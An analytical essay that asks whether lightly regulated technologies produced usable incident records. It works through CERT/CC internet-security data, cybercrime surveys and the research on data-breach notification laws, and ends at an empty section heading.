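# Did lightly regulated technologies leave regulators the incident data they later needed?

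## What is permissionless innovation, and what makes an incident record usable?

Permissionless innovation is the policy of letting people launch new products and business models without first asking a government for approval. Courts, enforcement agencies or new laws deal with any harm afterward. Much of the commercial internet developed this way in the United States, and drones, ride-hailing, cryptocurrency and most AI products have done so at least in part. The policy rests on the assumption that when a technology hurts people, somebody notices, writes it down and gets the record to an authority that can act on it.

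Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) defines the term as the view that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". Under this view, an invention goes ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm to society, and people deal with any problems later. Thierer, who wrote the book at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, contrasted this with the precautionary principle. That principle holds that governments should restrict or forbid an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm.

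Thierer's main argument, about learning, comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 against "trial without error". Wildavsky argued that if nobody may act before knowing the outcome, nobody can act at all, and existing hazards go on doing damage. Thierer also gives an example of the delay that asking permission can cause. Free World Dialup, an early internet-calling company, sought a ruling from the US Federal Communications Commission before it launched. The agency took eighteen months to agree that the heavier telephone rules did not apply. Skype's founders, who were abroad and had not asked, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The delay was real, but the story comes from the company's own lawyer, so it is weak evidence about why the company lost.

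### A matter of degree

Hardly anyone defends either position in its pure form. Thierer placed four responses to technological risk on a spectrum: prohibition, anticipatory regulation (licences, permits, mandatory defaults), "resiliency" (education, labelling, transparency), and adaptation through experience and social norms. He put the first two on the precautionary side and the last two on his own, and he accepted that regulation is sometimes necessary. In a 2017 talk that he posted on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he described his position as setting policy defaults "closer to green lights rather than red ones", and added that none of its advocates seemed to mean anarchy. He also granted that the precautionary principle comes in many strengths.

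With the early internet, drones, ride-hailing and cryptocurrency, a company or hobbyist could for some important period begin operating without prior approval (a licence, permit, exemption or clearance), at least for the activity that later worried regulators. None of these technologies was ever purely permissionless. Commercial use of the internet was illegal until 1989, according to Thierer. Aviation law already applied when hobbyists began to fly drones, taxi commissions fought the ride-hailing companies from the start, and parts of existing financial law covered crypto businesses.

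In July 1997 the Clinton White House published an early official statement of the policy, the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It set out five principles: the private sector should lead; governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade; where they had to step in, they should aim for a simple and predictable legal environment; they should recognise the internet's decentralised character; and the rules should work across borders. The *Framework* warned that regulators would struggle to keep pace with the technology and that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted".

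The White House also left itself room to change course. For electronic payments, it preferred "case-by-case monitoring" in the near term and acknowledged that government might later have to protect consumers or the soundness of the payment systems. It considered government action against online fraud appropriate. On privacy, it backed industry self-regulation and promised to re-evaluate if that did not work. These positions all assumed that someone would monitor what happened. But the White House did not say what would count as a failure of self-regulation on privacy, and it listed checking whether companies followed fair practices among the tasks of the industry's own schemes.

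The Framework still has admirers. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, restated its five principles as a model for AI policy.

### Why correction afterwards needs information

Thierer's preferred remedies are lawsuits for injury, property and contract law, disclosure, and action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against unfair or deceptive practices. All of them require facts about harm. An injured person has to know that a product caused the injury, and whose product it was. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The commission has said that speculative harms do not count. Thierer would also require a strict cost-benefit analysis of every proposed rule, with numbers where possible. A permissionless regime therefore demands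 strong evidence, but lets products go on sale without first requiring data from their makers, which is when a regulator could most easily have done so.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount. Regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability falls short because some of those who cause harm are never sued or cannot pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four factors that determine which works better: differences in knowledge between the authorities and private parties, the injurer's ability to pay, the chance of escaping suit, and administrative cost. A good incident record helps with the first and third by giving the regulator information about the risk and helping victims find out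 whom to sue.

Congress limited lawsuits over much of the internet early, when Section 230 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 shielded online intermediaries from liability for what other people posted. Thierer credits the provision with enormous economic growth, and he may be right. But a claim that cannot go forward produces little sworn evidence, so the shield also removed one way that harms come to light.

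Would the information turn up anyway? There are two plausible predictions, and they point in opposite directions.

The optimistic view is that wide use produces evidence no prior review could match. Suppose a product injures someone once in every million uses. A pre-launch trial of 10,000 uses would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing an injury, while ten million uses by the public would produce about ten. Release is often the only practical test for rare harms and for harms that appear only when people use a product in ways its designers did not foresee.

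The pessimistic prediction is that companies will have the evidence and withhold it. Government decisions depend on information that industry holds, and Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argued in *Securing Truth for Power* (published as *Seeking Truth for Power*) that no industry has an interest in sharing facts that will lead to costly regulation. A firm cannot take back what it has disclosed, and the government can use one firm's disclosure to regulate the entire sector. That gives firms a shared reason for silence, though it also means that a regulator may need only one of them to disclose. If this account of the incentives is right, a regulator in a permissionless regime could know less about the failures of a mature industry with millions of customers than a mid-level employee in that industry does.

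The predictions are compatible, because ten injuries in ten million uses can all be recorded only in a company's complaints database. So the disagreement is more about where the evidence goes than about whether experience produces it, and defenders of waiting do not always address that. In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), Dickinson extended the case for general-purpose common law to generative AI. He argued that legislatures and agencies cannot possibly gather the scattered, fast-changing information that good early rules would require. That is a fair objection to early rules, but it supports waiting only if someone receives the missing information in the meantime. Courts see only the harms that people sue over.

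### Entry in exchange for data

A third position would let companies operate without prior permission if they give regulators access to their data. In *Regulation, the Internet Way*, Grossman (2015) asked where governments could drop permission-based rules and grant "the freedom to operate in exchange for access to data". He observed that internet platforms already worked this way. An eBay seller needed no licence to start, but ratings and transaction records were later used to identify bad sellers.

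Grossman used Seattle as his example. In the spring of 2014, a city council committee voted on rules that would have capped ride-hailing cars at 300 across the city and limited each car to 16 hours a week. The final rules, that July, dropped the cap. Grossman outlined a different ordinance, which would let any for-hire car service opt out of the existing regulations if it used app-based dispatch and electronic payment, let drivers and passengers rate each other, and opened a data feed that the public could use to audit its safety, access, equity and performance.

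Unlike Thierer, Grossman stated the condition under which his approach fails. A relaxed approach to risk at the start, he wrote, "doesn't work if you can't instantly learn from any outcomes". He also conceded that large platforms would hesitate to hand over data unless escaping ordinary regulation was worth it to them, and that many agencies lacked both the technology and the staff to analyse a live feed. Grossman worked for Union Square Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in web and mobile platforms, so he had an interest in easier entry. The obstacles he conceded are more credible because they count against that interest.

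Grossman only partly addressed a further problem, which is that platforms' safety data can miss injuries to people who don't use them. He acknowledged the criticism that platforms' internal systems look after their own users and neglect outsiders, such as the neighbours of a short-term rental. A trip feed counts trips well, and a passenger's rating reflects the driver's manners and perhaps his driving, but a cyclist he knocks over has no account in the app and can't leave a rating. A regulator could therefore receive all the data Grossman's ordinance promised and still have a poor list of injuries.

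### What a count of reports can hide

Even a good list is easy to misread. The number of reports in any incident record is the product of four quantities:

R = E × h × d × p

Here R is the number of reports in some period, and E is exposure, the amount of use in that period, measured in units such as trips, flight hours, miles or conversations. The harm rate, h, is the number of harms per unit of exposure. People notice a share d of those harms and report a share p of the ones they notice. The equation holds by definition, as long as each report describes one real harm and no two reports describe the same one. Underreporting is the number of harms that happened, E × h, minus R.

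A hypothetical ride service carries more passengers in its second year than in its first and becomes safer. That year it also fits its cars with better sensors, so fewer harms go unnoticed, and simplifies the reporting form.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips (E) | 10 million | 12.5 million | +25% |
| Harms per million trips (h) | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Harms that happened (E × h) | 200 | 200 | none |
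| Share noticed (d) | 50% | 80% | +60% |
| Share of noticed harms reported (p) | 40% | 50% | +25% |
| Reports (R) | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| Reports per million trips | 4 | 6.4 | +60% |

Reports double while the harm rate falls by a fifth. Anyone who had only the count would think the service had become twice as dangerous. Dividing by trips, the usual correction, doesn't fix this, because reports per million trips still rise by 60 per cent. A rise in harm can also go unnoticed. If trips stayed level and the harm rate doubled, but the company let the share of harms it detected and reported fall by half, the record would show 40 reports in both years.

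The reported share p also depends on whose record we mean. It may be close to 1 for a company's internal log and close to 0 for the regulator's file on the same company, in which case both predictions about evidence are correct.

### Five tests

A regulator usually wants to know h and how it differs between companies, product versions or places. The regulator can work out h from incident reports only if the record passes five tests.

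An incident record must cover the kinds of event that people already know can happen. If the form has a box for collisions but none for assaults, the assault rate stays unknown however carefully people fill it in. The record should also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, where they are a known warning sign, because they may be common enough to reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

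The record must also classify events consistently, which requires a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories and definitions that everyone uses. If one company logs every contact between vehicles as a crash and another logs only those that injure someone, their crash counts will differ even if their vehicles are equally safe. Privacy harms are harder to define than broken bones, and Thierer admitted in his 2017 talk that neither camp had produced a widely shared definition of technological harm.

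A usable record also needs a measure of exposure, broken down in the same way as the incident reports. A national total of trips is little help to a city that wants to know the incident rate on its own streets or at night.

No incident record is complete, so the fourth test is whether outsiders can estimate what is missing. One way is to compare two independent lists. Suppose the police record 200 crashes in a year, insurers record 150, and 60 crashes appear on both lists. The insurers have recorded 30 per cent of the crashes the police know about. If they record the same share of all crashes, the true total is about 500, and about 210 crashes are on neither list. The method assumes that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Serious crashes tend to appear on both, so the estimate is usually too low. Even a rough estimate is far better than none, but this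 method can't provide one when a company holds the only record.

Finally, the regulator must be able to see the record in time to use it. A company's log might pass the other four tests but fail this one for years, until a lawsuit or a leak makes it public. How soon the regulator needs the record depends on when decisions are due. Thierer proposes that every new technology rule expire eighteen months to two years after enactment unless lawmakers renew it. On that timetable, incident data that reaches an agency three years late would arrive after at least one vote on whether to keep the rule.

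## What did the early internet record about attacks and fraud?

The main public count of attacks on the early internet came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a help desk at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell University released the Internet Worm, a program that exploited flaws in Unix to copy itself between computers. Apparently because of a programming error, it multiplied inside each machine until the machine could do nothing else, and many sites disconnected from the network to escape it. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, put the number of infected machines at 2,100 to 2,600, out of about 60,000 then online. Experts at MIT, Berkeley, Purdue and other sites analyzed the worm and sent out fixes. Before the month ended, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which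 sponsored the internet, had made that improvised team permanent as CERT/CC.

A system administrator who found an intruder could phone or email the centre, and its staff would help to close the security hole and alert other sites. Reporting was voluntary, and the centre could not fine or prosecute anyone. Staff would not confirm an incident to outsiders or tell one victim who the others were unless those sites agreed. They feared that naming a site would attract more attackers and that sites would then stop reporting. CERT/CC (2017), in a reissue of its annual report for 2003, said that organisations trusted it with sensitive facts because it had kept their identities confidential. Coglianese and colleagues said that firms withheld information because they feared costly regulation, but firms had little reason to fear that here because the centre could not regulate.

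### Seven years of files

In the spring of 1994 John Howard, a doctoral student in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon, asked the centre's staff what had been happening in internet security. They wanted to know too, but they could not tell him because they had kept their records to handle each day's calls. When an incident ended, they closed the file without analysing it.

Howard tried to answer his question from the files for 1989 to 1995. Up to May 1992, the files were mostly emails, more than 10,000 of them, in date order. He read them one by one, searched for matching site names and phrases, and grouped the messages that seemed to belong to the same incident. For the later period he worked from staff summaries, but staff often opened a separate summary for each site that reported, so he had to merge those too. He ended with 4,567 incidents, of which 268 (6 per cent) were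 false alarms, such as a software fault that looked like a break-in.

The merging made a large difference, as a comparison with the totals in CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* shows.

| Year | Published count | Reconstructed count |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 252 | 258 |
| 1991 | 406 | 372 |
| 1992 | 773 | 524 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 789 |
| 1994 | 2,341 | 1,280 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 1,277 |

By 1994 the published count was nearly double the reconstructed one, probably because several sites often reported the same intruder. In 1995, one count rose while the other fell.

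Howard needed a taxonomy to compare incidents. Most existing ones were lists of overlapping terms, so he classified attacks by the path an attacker takes. The attacker uses a tool to gain access, which produces a result that serves an objective. Howard defined an "attack" as a single attempt at unauthorised access or use, successful or not, and an "incident" as a group of attacks linked by who carried them out, where, how and when. He then labelled each incident by the worst thing the attacker achieved.

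Intruders gained "root" access, or full control of at least one machine, in 1,189 (28 per cent) of the 4,299 real incidents, and access to an ordinary user's account in 1,034 (24 per cent). Another 1,618 (38 per cent) were failed attempts, so the centre was collecting many near misses even though no rule required it. The other 458 involved misuse such as altering files, disclosing information or blocking a service.

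The number of incidents rose at least until 1994, but break-ins and failed attempts grew more slowly than the number of internet hosts (connected computers). The growth rate was about 19 per cent below that of hosts for root break-ins, 11 per cent below for account break-ins and 17 per cent below for failed attempts. Misuse grew about 9 per cent a year faster than hosts. Denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable by overloading or breaking it, grew about 50 per cent a year faster, though that figure is based on only 143 cases.

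Howard also divided incidents by the number of domains, roughly the number of organisations with their own internet name, and the result reversed. Root break-ins grew 36 per cent faster than domains, and the other two kinds of access incident nearly 30 per cent faster. He attributed this to a fall in the number of hosts per domain, and based his headline finding on hosts. That choice is easier to defend if intruders target individual machines than if they target organisations. His trend lines for the host figures also explained less than a quarter of the variation.

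### What the staff did not write down

The files had the least information on the questions a lawmaker would ask first. Only 35 of the 4,299 records gave specific information about the attackers, and only 56 mentioned an objective achieved. Of those 56, 44 concerned financial gain, mostly credit-card fraud. Staff noted some result of the attack in 419 cases. They logged 143 incidents that involved denial-of-service attacks but recorded an actual loss of service in six. Howard extracted eleven fields of data, none of which was for money lost or people affected.

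Some kinds of trouble hardly appear in the centre's records. Viruses come up in only five incidents, perhaps because a separate mailing list, VIRUS-L, already dealt with them. The centre did not consider software piracy a security matter and did not encourage people to report it.

Howard thought the records most likely reflected the centre's job. Staff needed to know how an intruder had got in and how far, so they recorded that. Once a site had the problem under control, it had less reason to keep in touch, and news of arrests or losses never reached the file, so a fraud investigator would have learned almost nothing from it. The records were more useful to engineers. Nearly half the incident records identified a specific weakness: 22 per cent involved passwords, and 10 per cent involved Sendmail, a widely used mail program. From this Howard could tell suppliers to stop shipping systems with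 insecure default settings and to stop sending passwords across the network unencrypted.

### How much went unreported

Howard estimated the gap between actual and reported incidents in two ways, starting with a university he called Site A, which had about 30,000 users and reported all its incidents to the centre. Site A accounted for 437 of the 4,299 incidents on record. Root break-ins made up 7 per cent of its incidents and 30 per cent of everyone else's, while failed attempts made up 73 per cent at Site A and 34 per cent elsewhere. Unless Site A was unusual, other sites were reporting their serious incidents but leaving many minor ones unreported. Howard multiplied Site A's incidents per host by the number of hosts on the internet and estimated 16,800 to 22,800 incidents for 1995. The centre's files held 1,168 real incidents for that year, or between one in 14 and one in 19 of the estimated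 total.

Howard's other method used two military exercises in which friendly teams attacked defence computers. Between 1992 and 1995 the Defense Information Systems Agency made 38,000 such attacks over the internet. About 24,700 succeeded. The sites noticed 988 of those and reported 267, or about one for every 140 attacks. In January 1995 an Air Force team attacked 1,248 machines at 15 bases, and the bases reported about one attack in eight. Howard suggested that the agency's figure might partly reflect its interest in a larger budget, since it had cited the results before Congress.

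An incident usually contains many attacks, and one report is enough to bring it to the centre's attention. So he calculated:

P(I) = 1 − (1 − P(A))^a

Here P(*A*) is the chance that a site reports any one attack, *a* is the number of attacks in the incident, and P(*I*) is the chance that the centre hears of the incident. He thought that *a* was between 10 and 1,000. If sites report one attack in 140, the centre has a 7 per cent chance of hearing about an incident of ten attacks, 51 per cent for one of a hundred, and 99.9 per cent for one of a thousand. If sites report one attack in eight, the centre has a 74 per cent chance of hearing about an incident of ten attacks.

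On this reasoning, Howard put the chance that the centre had missed an incident as serious as the 22 worst in its files at 4 per cent or less. (In *Security Incidents on the Internet*, a 1998 conference paper on the same study, he gave the number of severe cases as 25.) He estimated that the centre had heard of at least one in 2.6, and possibly nearly all, of the incidents that were above average in both length and number of sites.

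The figure for severe incidents matters most for policy, but there are good reasons to distrust it. The formula assumes that every attack has the same independent chance of producing a report. If undetectable intruders caused half of all thousand-attack incidents, and sites reported one in 70 attacks by other intruders, the average reporting rate would still be one in 140. But half of these incidents would go unreported, compared with about one in a thousand under the formula. Howard found that by 1995 the newest techniques hid attackers almost completely. His definition of a severe incident also required at least 87 messages to or from the centre, so an unreported incident could not qualify.

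Howard relied on the estimate in his policy arguments. In 1996 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had called for reports of all intrusions, modelled on the rule requiring telephone companies to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission. Howard replied that this might be unnecessary, because most significant incidents reached the centre anyway. In a footnote he dismissed mandatory reporting as unenforceable and bad for the internet market. He wanted a group of representative sites to volunteer to report everything, as Site A had, and the centre to publish classified data with the site names removed. The sample is the stronger part of his case because it would have measured underreporting directly, without depending on the formula.

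### From 9,859 to 137,529

CERT/CC continued to publish a raw count of reported incidents. When growth slowed in 1995, the centre offered three reasons, none of which concerned how often attackers broke in: newer response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were handling repeat incidents themselves, and staff had become better at recognising when several reports described the same intruder. The count stayed between 2,000 and 4,000 until 1998, then rose sharply. The figures below come from CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004), a technology site's copy of the centre's statistics page.

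| Year | Incidents reported | Change on year before | Vulnerabilities reported | Emails handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9,859 | +164% | 417 | 34,612 |
| 2000 | 21,756 | +121% | 1,090 | 56,365 |
| 2001 | 52,658 | +142% | 2,437 | 118,907 |
| 2002 | 82,094 | +56% | 4,129 | 204,841 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | +68% | 3,784 | 542,754 |

Reports grew fourteenfold between 1999 and 2003, partly because exposure (E in the identity R = E × h × d × p) grew. The Internet Domain Survey, the source of Howard's host figures, counted about 72 million hosts in January 2000 and about 233 million in January 2004, so E roughly tripled. The combined product of harm per host, noticing and reporting (h × d × p) therefore rose a little over fourfold.

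The series alone is not enough to separate changes in harm per host from changes in noticing and reporting within that remainder. Harm per host doubled if sites became twice as likely to notice and report an attack, but fell if they became five times as likely. Chad Dougherty, a security analyst at the centre, told the trade publication Datamation that the increase in 2001 came basically from greater awareness of what counts as an incident, which would mean it was mostly due to more noticing and reporting. He also pointed to large outbreaks that year, including the Code Red and Nimda worms, which caused real harm.

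The identity also holds only if each report describes one harm, and by this time that was far from true. One "incident" might involve a single site or thousands. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm slowed networks across the internet, and it makes little sense to ask whether that was one incident or one for each damaged machine. The centre's staff probably also knew less about each case than before. They handled about 13 emails for every incident counted in 1995, and just over two in 2001, even with requests for advice included.

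In 2004 CERT/CC stopped publishing its count of incident reports. It said, in a notice copied by CDRinfo, that automated tools had made attacks so common that the count provided little information about their scope and impact. The centre said it would work with others on better measures, such as the 2004 E-Crime Watch Survey. It was right about the count, but could have tried to repair it by merging duplicates, labelling each incident by the worst level of access and following a fixed sample of sites, all of which Howard had recommended seven years earlier.

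### Asking the victims

A survey reaches people who would never have called a hotline. The Computer Security Institute, a membership organisation for security staff, ran the best-known survey of the period with the FBI's San Francisco office. In the 2002 edition, 90 per cent of the 503 respondents had detected a breach in the past year, but only 34 per cent had reported intrusions to law enforcement, up from 16 per cent in 1996. So even among organisations that admitted a breach in the survey, about two-thirds had kept it from the police, often for fear of bad publicity. This fits the centre's files, where Howard found police or federal agents mentioned in only 237 incidents, although staff noted their involvement unevenly.

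The survey's loss figures are much less trustworthy. In 2002, 223 respondents gave figures for their losses, which totaled about $456 million. A year later, a sample of similar size reported about $202 million. The harm from computer crime is unlikely to have halved in that time.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explained how such swings arise. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so even a sample that represents the population well can misrepresent the losses. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people and scales up the results to 200 million adults. Each respondent then represents 200,000 adults, and one person's unverified claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The errors do not cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. In a 2006 FTC survey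 of identity theft, two answers would have added $37 billion to the estimate. Florêncio and Herley concluded that no faith can be placed in the findings of cybercrime surveys.

That verdict applies more to dollar totals than to yes-or-no questions, where each respondent counts only once. The 34 per cent who went to the police is a more reliable figure than the $456 million, though it still describes security professionals who chose to answer.

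Complaint databases filled in some of what CERT/CC had left out. The FTC opened its Consumer Sentinel database to law enforcement agencies in 1997, and complaints about online fraud rose from fewer than 1,000 that year to more than 25,000 in 2000. In May 2000 the FBI and the non-profit National White Collar Crime Center opened the Internet Fraud Complaint Center, later the source of the FBI's figures on cryptocurrency fraud. It received about 50,000 complaints in 2001 and about 125,000 in 2003, most often about online auctions. Complainants described the scheme and usually how much they had lost. But the growth is as hard to interpret as CERT/CC's, since publicity alone can bring in more complaints.

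A survey the FTC commissioned in 2003 gave it a rough measure of how much identity theft was missing from its complaint database. The survey suggested that nearly 10 million Americans had been victims in the previous year, while the database had taken in about 160,000 identity theft complaints in 2002, less than 2 per cent of that number. The survey counted offline theft too, and a small share of mistaken answers would inflate its total, but no plausible correction would bring the two numbers close.

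### Which tests the records passed

| Test | CERT/CC files, 1989–1995 | CERT/CC counts, 1996–2003 | FTC and FBI complaints, 1997–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known kinds of event | Partly: break-ins well, viruses and fraud hardly at all | Partly: worms and break-ins, little on losses | Partly: fraud against individuals |
| Classifies consistently | Yes, but only after the 1997 study | No | Partly: complainants chose the description |
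| Can be set against exposure | Partly: hosts and domains give opposite trends | Barely: hosts only | No: nobody counted online purchases to match |
| Gaps can be estimated | Yes for small incidents, doubtful for severe ones | No | Roughly, for identity theft |
| Open to the regulator in time | No | Totals only | Yes |

The best record of early internet security incidents covers 1989 to 1995, and it exists because one doctoral student, Howard, sorted through old email. His study appeared in April 1997, when the oldest incidents in it were more than eight years old. Howard wrote that, until then, knowledge of internet security had been too anecdotal to show what government policy should be or whether existing policy worked. Three months later, the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, in which it promised to monitor and step in where necessary.

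From 1997 the FTC held complaints in its own database and could sue based on them. This was the only record of the period that went directly to a regulator with power over the companies involved. It depended on victims knowing they had been cheated. Customers often had no way to know that a thief had copied their card number from a shop's server, and no general law required the shop to tell them until California's breach-notification law took effect in July 2003.

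## Did later disclosure laws fill the internet's gaps?

Disclosure laws filled some of the gaps, slowly and for one kind of incident at a time. California's came first, after a hacker broke into the state's payroll system in April 2002. The computers held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees. The trade magazine InformationWeek reported that two months passed before the employees found out. The governor signed a breach-notification bill that September.

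### A letter to the customer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) applied to state agencies and to anyone who did business in California. They had to tell every California resident whose unencrypted personal information an unauthorised person had acquired, or was reasonably believed to have acquired. "Personal information" meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or a bank or card number with any code needed to use it. A contractor that held data for another company had to alert that company at once.

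The law set no fixed deadline but required notice "without unreasonable delay", and the police could postpone it to protect an investigation. If notice would cost more than $250,000 or had to reach more than 500,000 people, a business could instead send emails, post a notice on its website and inform the statewide media.

The law did not require businesses to get a licence. The duty to notify came from holding Californians' data, so an online shop in Oregon could open without permission but still had to notify its Californian customers after a theft. Enforcement also came afterwards, when injured customers could sue for damages and a court could order a business to comply. Victims now learned that a theft had happened and whose database the data came from, information that a permissionless regime tends to lack.

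But the bill required notice only to the residents. It did not require anyone to send a copy to a regulator or set up a central list, so the letters did not create an incident record. A business also did not have to send letters about a theft it never noticed.

California later required any business that notified more than 500 residents about one breach to send the state attorney general a sample of the letter. *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a bill to speed up notices, cites more than 2,200 breaches reported to the attorney general since the start of 2021. The bill's author complained that people sometimes waited months or a year to be notified. Her first version gave businesses 15 days from discovering a breach to inform the attorney general. Industry objected that firms would not yet know how many people a breach had affected and would over-report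 to be safe. The final law took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it gives businesses 30 days from discovery to tell residents, with exceptions, and another 15 days to send the attorney general a copy, so the attorney general can still learn of a breach after residents do.

### Did the letters reduce identity theft?

By the end of 2009, 45 states had breach-notification laws. In the best-known evaluation of these laws, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the staggered adoption dates to test whether the laws worked. They could not compare breach counts from before and after adoption, because mandatory disclosure makes the count rise even if security improves. They used identity theft complaints to the FTC instead of data from the breach notices.

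The working version of the study sets out the design. The researchers obtained monthly complaint figures through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-years from 2002 to 2009, which gave 16 periods for each of 50 states, or 800 observations. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(T) = βL + controls + state effect + period effect + error

T is the number of identity theft complaints in one state in one half-year, and L is 1 if that state has a breach law in force and 0 if it does not. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for anything that changed nationwide. The controls include income, unemployment, and complaints about other kinds of fraud. β is then roughly the percentage change in complaints when a state adopts a law, compared with states that have not.

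Underreporting has little effect on this comparison if a similar fraction of cases goes unreported everywhere, because that fraction cancels out. A bigger problem is that a new law may make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to complain, which would hide a real fall in identity theft. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers per state.

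The estimated reduction was 5.7 per cent in the working version (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 9.8) and 6.1 per cent in the published article. An earlier version, whose data stopped at 2007, found only about 2 per cent, as the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. When the researchers split the effect by the age of the law, it appeared at twelve months but not at six or eighteen.

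The published abstract describes the 6.1 per cent as a fall in identity theft *caused by data breaches*. But T includes complaints about all identity theft, including stolen wallets, so the percentage should apply to the total. Surveys and case files cited in the working version suggest that companies were the source of between 12 and 35 per cent of identity theft. If the laws affected only that part, a 5.7 per cent fall in the total means that breach-related theft fell by between 16 and 48 per cent. That would be a large effect for notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than one in ten of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Companies may also have tightened their security, but the study did not measure this. A modest benefit is plausible, but the evidence for its size is weak, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still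 calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled".

### Were breaches becoming more common?

Other researchers did use the notices, through lists that non-profit groups compiled from press reports and government websites. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) used a list of 4,571 publicised US breaches from 2005 to September 2015, compiled by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian privacy group. Of these breaches, 2,253 had a usable count of exposed records.

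Security companies were reporting alarming growth at the time. Symantec, for example, said the number of exposed records had risen 493 per cent between 2012 and 2013, but correcting the size of one breach from 200 million records to 3.1 million cut the increase to 282 per cent.

Edwards and his co-authors looked for a trend that did not depend on a few giants. Breach sizes roughly followed a log-normal distribution: their logarithms formed the familiar bell curve, while the raw sizes had a long tail of enormous cases. The researchers let the centre of the distribution move over time:

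μ(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + …

They then tested how many of these terms the data justified, using a criterion that penalises each extra term. The best model kept only the constant, β₀. The same was true for the number of breaches per day, and for breaches of at least 500,000 records taken separately. The typical accidental breach exposed 383 records and the typical malicious one 3,141, with no trend over ten years. In simulations with no trend, the annual total of exposed records still rose by at least 282 per cent in about one year in six.

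So the yearly totals were poor evidence of growth. It is harder to say whether the number of breaches had stopped growing, because the study measured publicised breaches, the R in R = E × h × d × p. Only California had a breach law before 2005, and nearly every state had one by 2015, so companies probably disclosed a larger share of the breaches they noticed. If they did, a flat count could mean that the underlying number fell. But the list may also have caught a shrinking share of disclosed breaches. In 2014 it had 330 breaches, while a list from the Identity Theft Resource Center, another non-profit, had 783.

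Edwards and colleagues acknowledged that many breaches might go unreported, but saw "no obvious reason" why those should differ in size or frequency from the ones on the list. Their result for large breaches is more believable than the rest, because a loss of half a million records is hard to hide. Edwards and colleagues also forecast a 16 per cent chance of a breach of at least 130 million records within three years, and the credit bureau Equifax disclosed one two years later.

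### How many breaches stayed hidden

There was reason to expect the unlisted breaches to differ from the listed ones. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, found that which breaches became public depended heavily on the wording of each state's law. In 2014 the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published the breach notification letters they received. These four states had 14 per cent of US firms but supplied about 40 per cent of the breaches on the Identity Theft Resource Center's list. The list included many small breaches from states where the attorney general published letters. In states where firms had to tell neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, the typical listed breach was much larger, probably because one of the thousands of people notified had called a reporter.

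The researchers used 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 to calculate the number reported per firm in each sector of each state. They assumed that firms in the same sector were equally likely to suffer a breach in any state, so differences between states would reflect differences in their laws. They also repeated the analysis without financial companies and other businesses, which often operate in several states, because this complicates the comparison.

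| Provision in the state's law | Effect on reported breaches, all sectors | Without finance and business |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives and publishes notices | +43% | +28%, not statistically significant |
| Attorney general receives but does not publish them | +5%, not significant | −12%, not significant |
| Company must tell credit agencies | +34% | +24% |
| Company may stay silent if it judges harm unlikely | −21% | +2%, not significant |

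Bisogni and colleagues estimated that the public would have heard of 1,264 breaches in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had published breach notices, required companies to notify credit agencies and dropped the exemption for harmless breaches. By that estimate, companies noticed another 483 breaches that never became public.

The results in the second column, which leave out the multistate sectors, weaken the estimate. The researchers wrote that the direction of their results did not change without those sectors, but the effect of the harmless-breach exemption, which accounts for over a quarter of the gap, disappears. Publication by attorneys general still looks important, though less certainly. The estimate also excludes breaches that nobody detected and those that companies would have concealed under any law, so the full number of hidden breaches could be far higher.

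Retail and miscellaneous businesses reported the fewest breaches per firm. Medical providers reported nine times as many and educational institutions twelve times as many. In the breach notification letters from retail and miscellaneous businesses, accidental disclosures made up an unusually small share of breaches and hacking an unusually large share. The researchers took this as a sign that these businesses were failing to notice their own mistakes, so a regulator who relied on the counts could overestimate how safe they were.

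The letters also contained dates. On average, companies notified people 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after the breach itself. Thefts by insiders took about five times as long to come out as accidental disclosures. No one could have calculated these delays from CERT/CC's published totals.

### A duty to report but not to look

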